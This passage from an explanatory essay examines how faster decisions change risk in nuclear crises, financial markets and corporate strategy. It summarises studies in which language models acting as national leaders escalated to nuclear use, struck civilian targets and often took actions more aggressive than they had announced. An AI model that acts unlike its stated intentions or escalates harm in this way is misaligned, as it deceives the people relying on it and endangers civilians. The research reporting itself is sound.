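Holding back is better when P is below 1 − h. With h at 0.5 and P at 20%, holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so neither side attacks deliberately. With P at 80%, holding back is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so both sides attack and get nothing, although both wanted peace. One unreliable side is enough to cause this, because the other side expects an attack and so attacks, and the unreliable side, expecting that, attacks too.

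Because a surprise attack can fail, it is worth less, and peace can survive a higher risk of accidents than it could if surprise always worked.

| Value of a successful surprise attack (peace = 1) | Highest P at which peace holds, if surprise always works | Highest P, if surprise works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 55% |
| 1.2 | none: both attack anyway | 40% |

Speed matters here because it makes a surprise attack more likely to succeed. Suppose a successful attack is worth 0.9, and AI lets each side find and strike the other's missiles so quickly that a surprise attack always succeeds, rather than half the time. The highest risk of accidental attack at which peace holds then falls from 55% to 10%, even though neither side's intentions have changed.

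Better accuracy can have the same effect. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a working group convened by RAND worried that faster and smarter analysis of intelligence could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable. Both sides understand that a first strike is more attractive to a country that knows exactly where the other keeps its missiles.

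The players' fears don't feed on each other in this model, though Schelling expected them to ("he thinks we think he'll attack"). If both sides know the risks, either P is low enough for both to hold back, or it is too high and attack becomes certain. The spiral appears only when he adds an imperfect warning system. Each side must then decide how much evidence of an attack to require before it "retaliates". A frightened side requires less, which makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm. That increases the danger to its opponent, which then requires less evidence too.

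Both sides can end up with lower thresholds than either would want if they could agree on them. In the version of the model where the two sides are identical and prefer peace to a successful attack, both would be better off with no warning systems at all. This result comes from a simple model and is hardly a policy proposal, but it shows how much each side's own interest can differ from their joint interest.

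### Less time to explain a mistake

Faster cycles also mean more moves, and each one may go wrong. Suppose two navies confront each other for an hour, and each move by either side has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, such as a drone firing at the wrong ship.

| Time between moves | Moves in an hour | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 4% |
| 1 minute | 60 | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 97% |

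These numbers depend on the risk per move staying the same. Schelling found that spreading a fixed total risk over more turns does not change whether the players attack. A fast cycle could therefore in principle be as safe as a slow one, but only if each ten-second move carried about one-ninetieth of the risk of a fifteen-minute move.

A mistake is also more dangerous if the other side responds before anyone can explain it. Suppose a captain needs five minutes to learn that a drone fired in error and tell the other navy. The explanation may arrive before the reply if moves come every 15 minutes, but about 30 more moves will have followed if they come every ten seconds. A financial exchange can pause trading when automated systems react to one another too quickly, as one did in the flash crash of 2010, but nobody has the authority to pause two militaries.

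Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans speak of "hyperwar", according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021). Competition might make it seem necessary for leaders to hand operations to machines, but they could then lose control of escalation and find the war harder to end.

RAND explored this danger in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). In the scenario, China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that people might not care much. But the simulated conflict escalated until people died. Yuna Wong, the lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that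 afterwards "it was a different game". The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

The players also changed how autonomously their systems operated, to show resolve. This resembles what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. In his example, an armed hitchhiker threatens a driver, who speeds up until the risk of a crash persuades the hitchhiker to throw away the gun. Speeding works as a threat only because it endangers the driver too. A country that gives its drones more freedom to fire makes a similar threat, and it may be reluctant to accept safeguards that remove the danger, because it would lose its leverage.

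RAND's researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. They wrote this before today's language models existed, so it needs to be tested with current models. The game was exploratory, and a single game can show one way a crisis might escalate but not how likely that is.

Remote control can also obscure signals. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a game about a crisis in the South China Sea in which both superpowers deployed large forces of unmanned submarines, ships and aircraft. Remote operators perceive much less of what is happening around a vessel, even when the link works. A captain on the bridge might see that an approaching boat is turning away, while someone watching a screen hundreds of kilometres off might not.

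### Warnings that are probably false

Nuclear attack is so rare that even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way, and a satellite system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. An alarm would then mean a real attack only about 1% of the time, by the same base-rate calculation as in the earlier missile launcher example.

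The second column in the next table uses these figures. The third is for a crisis in which the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 before any alarm. The ground radar is independent of the satellites and equally reliable.

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, in calm times | Chance of a real attack, in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | 1% | 50% |
| Satellite alarm, and radar detects missiles | 50% | 99% |
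| Satellite alarm, but radar detects nothing | 0.01% | 1% |

In a crisis, the first alarm tells a leader only that there is about an even chance the attack is real. Waiting for radar makes the leader nearly certain whether or not there is an attack. But radar needs time to detect missiles, and a leader who must decide before then loses most of the benefit.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, faced roughly this problem in September 1983, when satellites detected what appeared to be incoming American missiles. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) explains that ground-based radars would have detected real missiles as they rose over the horizon, but the radars showed nothing. Petrov still put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He relied on his gut and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The alarm was false, caused by sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds.

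If the Soviet radars had been as reliable as the one in the table, and they had still detected nothing once any missiles had had time to come into view, Petrov's estimate should have fallen from 50% to about 1%. We don't know how reliable he thought the radars were, and detecting nothing in the first few minutes would have been only weak evidence. A little more time could therefore have helped him a great deal, with no drawback except the delay.

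Petrov did not wait until he was sure, however. At even odds, reporting an attack makes sense only if missing a real one would be at least as bad as helping to start a nuclear war by mistake. He apparently thought missing one would be less bad, or gave the lack of radar confirmation more weight than his stated odds suggest.

Scharre uses the story to argue for keeping a human involved, since a machine would have done what its programming required. That is a reasonable point, but a very simple program would also have got this case right if it had required confirmation from the radars. Petrov applied a check that the alarm did not include. Designers can add such checks when they think of them in advance, so a person is most valuable when a situation calls for a check the designers didn't think of.

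A good outcome also does not show that the system was safe. Schelling points out that someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has learned little about the risk of the next.

### Language models in simulated crises

The first studies of language models in crises, from 2024, found worrying behaviour in models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the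 experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They announced their intentions publicly but chose their actions privately, so they could bluff. The simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

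The models played 21 games over 329 turns. Nine games had no explicit deadline. The other twelve had one, but six of them ended well before it. Deadlines greatly changed the results. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

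Payne scored escalation on a scale where 125 meant nuclear signalling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear attack, and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

In one game, GPT-5.2 built up a record of restraint over 18 turns. On the 19th, just before the deadline, it chose a large campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "controlled" and limited to military targets. The accident rule turned this into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had correctly noticed that its opponent's threats and actions did not match, but it wrongly predicted a conventional attack as time ran out.

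Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

Payne's results are good evidence that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another. They are weaker evidence about speed, because the deadline limited the number of turns, not the time to think about each one. A player about to lose on the last turn has little reason to hold back, however long it has to decide. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

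The scoring encouraged escalation too. The side that took the more escalatory action in a turn usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some of the nuclear use may therefore reflect skilful play under those rules more than a readiness to advise a real leader to use nuclear weapons.

Jensen and colleagues got a very different result by asking for a single decision at a time. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each version of each question five times. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers about escalation, but the share of these answers in which a model either threatened or used them ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM).

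The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Three models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, with added sentences that described the state's survival as at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Changing the country had a larger effect: the average rate of nuclear choices was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

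*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured harm to civilians instead. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 directed military operations in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three models targeted civilian objects, which violates international humanitarian law, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

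The models' average score for tolerance of civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that stopped after the first few turns would have missed this increase. However, Drinkall used ordinary commercial models and doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

### What happens when a person takes the advice

In these studies, the models made the decisions themselves. A real leader would more likely see a model's recommendation alongside the views of generals, diplomats and intelligence officers, and could reject it. None of the results show how often leaders would do so. The medical puzzle experiment described earlier suggests that leaders in a hurry may follow more bad advice, but its participants were treating imaginary aliens and had no other advisers to consult.

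The instability that Jensen and colleagues found could matter even if leaders treat the advice sceptically. A leader who asks once sees one recommendation with a plausible rationale, and no sign that the same model might have recommended something else if asked again. Staff could ask the question several times and report any disagreement, which takes little extra time with a fast model.

A cautious recommendation can be more dangerous than an aggressive one. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game about Taiwan in which an AI played the US National Security Council in one version and people did in another. The AI council was more cautious, and China invaded Taiwan. The human council chose not to defend two outlying islands by force, but it escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed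 down. Each council faced only one crisis, so chance could easily explain the difference, but counting aggressive moves doesn't measure the risk of war.

A fair test would also compare people advised by AI with people who decide without it, because people can escalate quickly on their own. *Fear, Pride or Miscalculation Could Start a War in the Pacific*, in The Maritime Executive, describes a War College simulation of a US–China crisis in which each side feared that restraint would invite aggression, and talk of nuclear options began early. Jensen and colleagues call for experiments on how people and models interact, and for experts to respond to the same scenarios as the models. Without these, simulations of AI models can identify those that behave badly, but they can't show whether a government with AI advisers would be more or less likely to start a war.

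### When speed gives leaders more time

Faster analysis can slow a crisis down if leaders use the time it saves to think. Suppose missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, and the staff normally needs ten minutes to identify a launch and five to brief the leader, which leaves 15 minutes to decide. If software identifies the launch in one minute, the leader has 24. The extra nine minutes could be enough to hear from a second sensor, call the other government or find out that sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a false alarm.

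More accurate warning also helps. If AI cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% without missing more attacks, a system that now gives 100 false alarms would give one. In calm times, a single alarm would still mean a real attack only about half the time, so leaders would still need a second source. But they would have to decide whether an alarm was real far less often, and each side would have less reason to fear an accidental attack by the other.

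This is a strong argument for using AI in warning systems, and it seems right about the potential benefit, but it is unclear what governments would do with the time. A government could instead plan to launch nine minutes earlier, and its rival, unable to see which choice it had made, might prepare for the worse one. Schelling also cautioned that some improvements in warning technology can lead a side to choose a more sensitive setting, which produces more false alarms.

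More accurate evidence about whether an attack is happening helps both sides, but more accurate evidence about where the opponent's missiles are helps one side to attack and so frightens the other. An AI system that analyses satellite images may well provide both kinds of evidence, and a government that buys it to detect attacks cannot easily promise never to use it to locate missiles.

### Deliberate delay and forces that survive

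A government can wait only if it would still be able to respond later. As with the air-defence crew that might hit an airliner, how certain it should be before attacking depends on how much worse a mistaken attack would be than failing to respond to a real one by the enemy. Missiles that can survive a first strike make waiting less dangerous, so a government that has them should require more certainty.

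Air Force Magazine introduced Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) with a call for forces that do not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when an alarm sounds, and above all for forces that can survive. Having forces that can survive an attack makes delay safer than ordering officers to be patient does. If a country's missiles are vulnerable, a known rule that it will wait ten minutes may even encourage an opponent to strike within that time.

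Promises to wait are also hard to verify. An inspector can count radars but can't check how much evidence a leader will require in a future crisis, and a broken promise might come to light only when war began. Schelling therefore suggested arrangements that each side can observe, such as forces designed to be poor at surprise attack. In the earlier table, making surprise work only half the time raised the tolerable risk of accidents from 10% to 55%. A country can benefit from limiting its own ability to surprise an enemy, because doing so removes the enemy's reason to strike first.

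The same reasoning can justify helping an opponent. A richer country might pay to improve its rival's warning system, since a false alarm there could destroy both. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that such cooperation with an enemy was compatible with a serious military policy. Such cooperation is harder to arrange when the system relies on secret software, because engineers who explained how to reduce its errors might also reveal how to fool it.

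### Crisis communication and human control

The Maritime Executive concludes from the War College simulation that governments need to prepare crisis channels and ways to de-escalate in advance. This is especially important when forces respond quickly, because officials who wait until a drone has fired to find out whom to call are already late. The channels must also reach the people who can stop the forces, since a foreign minister's apology does little if the other side's drones will keep returning fire until a commander changes their settings.

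A message may be a lie. In Payne's games, the models' actions matched their announcements only about 70% of the time, and once a crisis became serious, Claude usually did something more aggressive than it had announced. A claim that a shot was accidental is more convincing if the side making it also does something a liar would be reluctant to do, such as withdrawing the drones. Such actions take time, which is another reason to build in a pause before an automatic response.

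Human control over nuclear weapons has the broadest official support of these safeguards. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form by August 2026 that humans would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, and the other two are Israel and North Korea.

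The pledges address the most alarming possibility, a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. But AI can still influence the warning assessment and the options a leader receives. A president with three minutes to decide, an alarm and a recommendation based on the same satellite data would still count as in control under the pledges. Petrov also had separate evidence from radars, which showed no missiles. To give future leaders a similar chance to recognize a false alarm, governments would have to protect an independent source of evidence and enough time to consult it, neither of which the pledges mention.

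## Financial markets: races measured in microseconds

Financial markets give the cleanest measurements of what being faster is worth. They hold tens of thousands of contests over speed every day, whereas nobody can rerun a nuclear crisis to find out whether an extra minute would have helped. An exchange's computers record when each order arrived, and the share price a moment later shows how much the winner gained. The effect of speed is also easier to isolate in markets than in war, where the winner may have had better intelligence or more tanks. Rival firms see the same public prices, so when one beats another to a trade, the reason is usually speed.

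Hasty mistakes also do less harm in markets than in war, because a trader who buys the wrong share can normally sell it at a small loss.

### One race

Firms called market makers post offers to buy and sell, known as quotes. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, and a market maker on the second offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00. A large purchase on the first exchange then pushes the price there up to £10.03, so the offer on the second is out of date. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers trade automatically in fractions of a second, detect this at almost the same time and send orders to buy at £10.00. The market maker's computer also detects the change and sends a message to cancel the offer.

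The second exchange handles these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buyer's order comes first, that firm gets shares worth £30 more than it paid, and everyone else receives a failure message. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Every firm knows what the price change means, so orientation, in Boyd's sense, gives almost no advantage. Firms therefore spend on microwave links between cities, on chips that run their trading rules in hardware, and on sites next to exchanges or on the exchanges' roofs.

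### Shorter races for the same prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices normally move together, but over intervals of a millisecond (a thousandth of a second) they stop doing so, and one is briefly out of date. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, the median opportunity to profit from this lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the opportunities stayed just as profitable. The profit depends on how far the price has jumped, and a faster computer only lets a trader collect it sooner.

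Measuring races across a whole market was harder than measuring them for one pair of assets, because ordinary exchange data leave out failed orders, so researchers could not see who had lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same quote, some succeeded and some failed, and the second acted too soon to be reacting to the first.

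| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537 |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) |
| Median winning margin | 46 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Races that had lost money one second later | about 20% |

Races in an average FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day, but more than a fifth of the trading happened in them. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost by chance, because the exchange's computers take slightly varying times to pass messages on.

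### Why matching a rival leaves nobody ahead

Suppose five equally fast firms compete for £1 million a year, so each wins £200,000 on average. One of them spends £100,000 on a quicker link and starts winning nearly every race. The other four have to buy the link too or give up. Once all five have it, each wins £200,000 again but is £100,000 worse off. Each firm had a good reason to buy, but together they wasted £500,000. The same thing happens in the duel model when both players speed up.

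The London results are similar. Even firms among the fastest in the market lost races about as often as they won them. The six most active firms accounted for over 80% of both wins and losses. The firm with the most wins came first in 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%, while the runner-up won 18% and lost 27%.

Speed did give these firms an advantage over slower ones. The top six did about 80% of the buying and selling against outdated quotes, but firms outside that group had posted 58% of the quotes they hit. Market makers protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, a cost that all investors pay. Aquilina and colleagues put it at roughly half a penny per £100 traded. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share trading worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks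 at one exchange, and the firms have become faster since, so it is more useful as a rough guide to scale than as a current total.

### Quick signals and careful analysis

Most information needs more interpretation than a price change does. *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2017) models a market in which a trader can act immediately on a "raw" signal, such as a program's reading of a company announcement, or later on a "processed" one, such as an analyst's study of the accounts.

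In the model, an asset will pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its price starts at 0.50. The raw signal reveals the true payoff with probability θ and is otherwise noise. The processed signal arrives one period later and shows whether the raw signal was information or noise.

Suppose θ is 75% and the raw signal is good. If enough fast traders buy on it, the price jumps to 0.875. An analyst who then confirms the signal can earn only 0.125 per share, instead of the 0.50 she would have earned if the price had not moved. But if she finds that the signal was noise, she can sell the asset at 0.875 when it is worth 0.50 on average. Early trading therefore lowers her profit when the raw signal is right and raises it when the signal is wrong. The table shows her average profit, assuming that few other traders have the processed signal.

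| How often the raw signal is information (θ) | Analyst's profit if fast traders have not moved the price | Analyst's profit if they have |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Cheaper raw signals attract more fast traders, who move the price more often. When θ is above about 29%, this always reduces demand for careful analysis. The cutoff is below the 50% in the table because analysts also compete with one another. When θ is below 29%, cheaper raw signals can increase demand for analysis because there is more noise to correct, but only if raw signals are already cheap and analysis is expensive.

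The effect of cheaper raw signals on prices depends on the cost of analysis. If analysis is cheap, traders buy a lot of it, and cheaper raw signals reduce that demand and make the later price less informative. At intermediate costs, the later price can become more or less informative. If analysis is so expensive that nobody buys it, cheaper raw signals can only make prices more informative.

One of Dugast and Foucault's numerical examples sets θ at 75% and uses an intermediate cost of analysis. By their formulas, if nobody sells the raw signal, the early price contains no information about the payoff, but the later price removes 67% of the uncertainty (measured as variance). If the raw signal is free, the early price already removes 56%. Nobody then produces the analysis, because it would not earn back its cost, so the later price also removes only 56% instead of 67%.

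In April 2013, someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1%, apparently in part because trading programs reacted to words like "explosions", and recovered within three minutes once the report proved false. Traders who checked the report could profit at the expense of those who sold without checking.

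Evidence for the long-run effect is thinner. Dugast and Foucault cite research by Weller, who found that prices contained less information about future earnings where algorithmic traders were more active. This is a correlation, and algorithmic traders may simply prefer certain shares. Dugast and Foucault also cite a study in which prices became less informative over time for US shares as a whole but more informative for the large companies in the S&P 500. The researchers attributed this pattern to changes in which firms list on the stock market.

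In the model, making the processed signal cheaper never makes prices less informative. The effect of AI therefore depends on which kind of signal it makes cheaper, and language models could lower the cost of both. They can classify a headline in a second or compare hundreds of documents that no analyst has time to read. More data won't necessarily improve analysis, though. *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025), which presents a later model, found that abundant data can lead quantitative investors to search less hard for precise signals.

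### Language models reading the news

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested GPT-4 on headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all published after the model's training data ended. The model classed each headline as good, bad or neutral for the share price. For overnight news, a portfolio based on its answers moved in the predicted direction on 93% of days. The opening price already reflected that first move, so nobody could have earned it by trading at that price. Over the following day, the portfolio moved in the predicted direction 58% of the time and gained an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

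The strategy was still very profitable when trading costs were 0.05% for buying and then selling, but it lost money at 0.2%. The remaining movement was strongest in the shares of small companies, which usually cost more to trade.

Traders could benefit from GPT-4's reading of the news without reacting within microseconds, or even minutes. For news published during trading hours, that reading did not significantly predict the price over the first 15 minutes. A trader who bought the share 15 minutes after the news and held it until the next day's close would still have gained about 0.3% more after a good headline than after a neutral one. Before trading costs, replacing a quarter of the portfolio each day instead of all of it hardly reduced returns relative to risk. At a trading cost of 0.1%, it slightly improved them.

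Prices adjusted immediately to earnings reports and clinical trial results, but more slowly to share dealing by company insiders and presentations at healthcare conferences, whose meaning is less obvious.

The advantage faded. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which compares average return with its variability, fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that traders' adoption of language models contributed. Adoption may explain the later decline, but it can't explain much of the first and largest drop, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022.

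A stricter test on recent models found even less to earn. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, fixed their analysis before unsealing the share prices for January to July 2026. Their models read news about S&P 500 companies up to 9:15 a.m., 15 minutes before the market opened, and gave probabilities for how each share would perform. The researchers measured how well each day's ranking of the shares matched their actual moves, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

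| Model | Match with the move from previous close to open | Match with the move after the open |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial models | 0.074 to 0.077 | about 0 |
| Model trained on 2024–2025 financial news | 0.015 | 0.010 |

The commercial models interpreted the news correctly on average, but too late to trade on it at the open. For one of these models, a score near 0.075 meant that the fifth of shares with the best readings beat the fifth with the worst by 0.81 of a typical day's move. Some of that movement happened in early trading, before the models processed the news, so the score overstates how much they forecast.

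The specially trained model's results show why good scores on past data need caution. Its whole-day score was 0.055 and 0.065 in two trial quarters of 2025 but 0.020 in the sealed period, too low to rule out chance. Dehkordi and colleagues had also hidden the companies' names, in case models remembered what happened to them. The commercial models could still pick the right company from four candidates 62% to 74% of the time. Developers released these models after the test period, so the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Their failure after the open is more convincing because that knowledge would have helped them.

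AI may still offer an advantage in smaller companies, or in work that takes longer than reading the morning's news. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, found that language models' assessments of companies' outlook were associated with returns over the following month, and that the association was generally stronger at longer horizons. It was also stronger for companies that many analysts already followed. Lehner and Lopez-Lira conclude that investors have more difficulty combining information scattered across many documents than noticing it. If this holds up in a sealed test, it would be the best case so far for using AI to understand more instead of reacting sooner.

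But AI also makes errors of interpretation. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models forecast returns from past ones. The models predicted that trends would continue, although individual shares tend to reverse, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. A trading program that used those ranges to size its bets would bet too much.

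### Errors that compound

On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, then recovered most of the loss in under half an hour. US regulators traced the fall partly to one investor's program for selling 75,000 stock index futures. The program set its selling pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price.

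High-frequency firms bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. The program based its sales on trading volume, as if volume measured demand. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If the firms then pass the same contracts around twice as fast, volume doubles and the program sells 1,800, even though there are no new buyers. Each firm followed its own rules, and the damage came from how those rules interacted. The exchange disputed how much this one seller mattered, and other causes probably contributed.

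Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 happened inside a single firm, which at the time handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the sequence of events.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held a function the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned on that function. The old function was supposed to stop when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted how much of the order had been filled and had not retested the rest of the function.

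When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which sent orders for them without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second, and was left with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. Knight lost over $460 million getting out of them, or about $10 million for every minute the error ran.

Knight had a chance to catch the mistake. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. The SEC acknowledged that Knight had not designed them as alerts and that staff generally did not read them. After the open, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. At the error's average pace, an automatic stop at that limit would have triggered within about a second. Staff instead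 tried to diagnose the fault while trading continued, and they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

### Halts, speed bumps and batch auctions

A trading halt gives people and programs time to find out whether a price move makes sense. During the flash crash, the Chicago futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after it resumed. Five seconds is too short for people to confer but long for a computer, and the pause interrupted the feedback between trading volume and selling. One episode can't show what would have happened without the pause, but the timing is consistent with it having helped. Halts triggered by price are less effective at catching an error inside one firm. Of the 154 stocks involved in Knight's error, only 37 moved by more than 10% while the firm made over half the trades.

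Speed bumps are small deliberate delays to incoming orders, and their effect depends on which messages they delay. If an exchange delays every message equally, including cancellations, the same firm still arrives first. Delaying only orders that would trade against a quote gives the market maker time to cancel the quote. About 90% of the London races were won by less than 200 microseconds, so even a very short delay might prevent many of them, although slower market makers would need a longer one. But a market maker could also withdraw an offer while an ordinary investor's order is waiting to reach it.

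Budish and colleagues prefer frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trades them all at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of a batch, or about one time in 10,000. Firms whose orders arrive in the same batch have to compete on price. In the earlier example, buyers who all want the £10.00 offer would bid the price up towards £10.03, so most of the £30 would go to the market maker. US exchanges already use single-price auctions to open and close the trading day.

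Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They calculated this from the cost of existing races, but traders might change their behaviour in other ways if an exchange switched to batching. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching would make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers would offer more shares near the current price. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on results from a market that made the change. The firms that profit from races have a strong incentive to oppose the change.

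Of the three remedies, batch auctions deal most directly with the wasteful race, since they remove nearly all the benefit of being a microsecond faster. They do much less about bad information. A program that misreads a headline can still trade on it many batches before anyone checks the story. With auctions every tenth of a second, Knight's server could have kept sending mistaken orders through 27,000 of them.

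Catching errors like Knight's requires a check inside the firm that works as fast as the trading. A US rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, but the rule alone was not enough. As an example of a missing control, the SEC cited a comparison of the orders entering the router with the orders leaving it. That morning, the comparison would have shown 212 orders going in and millions coming out.

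## Companies: strategic choices and cyber defence

Trading firms compete in the same way thousands of times a day, so they soon learn how much speed is worth. A company choosing a new product line gets far less feedback. It may face one such choice a year, wait two years for the result, and have no way to recover the money if the choice was wrong. The same company's security staff may make hundreds of small decisions a day against intruders who adapt to each one.

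### Fast decisions at eight computer firms

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, found that executives at eight microcomputer firms did not achieve speed by skipping steps, contrary to what many management researchers had assumed. She interviewed every member of the firms' top teams in the mid-1980s and timed one or two major decisions at each firm, from the first deliberate step to the commitment to act. Four firms were fast and four were slow.

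| | Fast firms | Slow firms |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 1.5 to 4 months | 6 to 18 months |
| Options considered | 2 to 4, all at once | 2, usually one after the other |
| Operations meetings per week | 2 or 3 | 0 to 2 |

The fast teams used more information than the slow ones, but it was about the present. They tracked orders, cash, stock and competitors' moves daily or weekly. One slow firm, which Eisenhardt calls Omicron, spent about six months forecasting technical trends. In Boyd's terms, the fast teams had done much of their orienting before the decision came up.

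Firms that considered several options at once saved time because they had alternatives when one failed. Zap, a fast firm that needed cash, negotiated with several possible partners while arranging bank credit and preparing to sell shares. When its first choice withdrew, it quickly made a deal with the second. Presidential, a slow firm, spent nine months on one product option, and when that collapsed it needed another five months to find a replacement. Suppose each negotiation takes three months and fails half the time. A firm that tries one partner at a time needs six months on average, while a firm that talks to three at once has an 88% chance of a deal after three months.

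The slow firms did not use their extra months for careful analysis. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on one product for most of a year, met opposition from the whole team, and then made a snap decision to develop a different product that nobody had seriously analysed. At Presidential, an executive complained that deciding by consensus "gave everyone veto power". The chief executives of fast firms also consulted the whole team, but relied most on one or two experienced colleagues.

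Sales rose by at least 50% at all four fast firms after the study. Among the slow firms, Neutron went bankrupt, Presidential's sales fell by 30% and Alpha's barely moved. Omicron recovered after it replaced its chief executive, whom colleagues had blamed for procrastinating. Eisenhardt calls the link between speed and performance "tenuous", because many other things affect performance, and she warns that an impulsive executive's snap decisions might have turned out very differently.

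### When speed goes with performance

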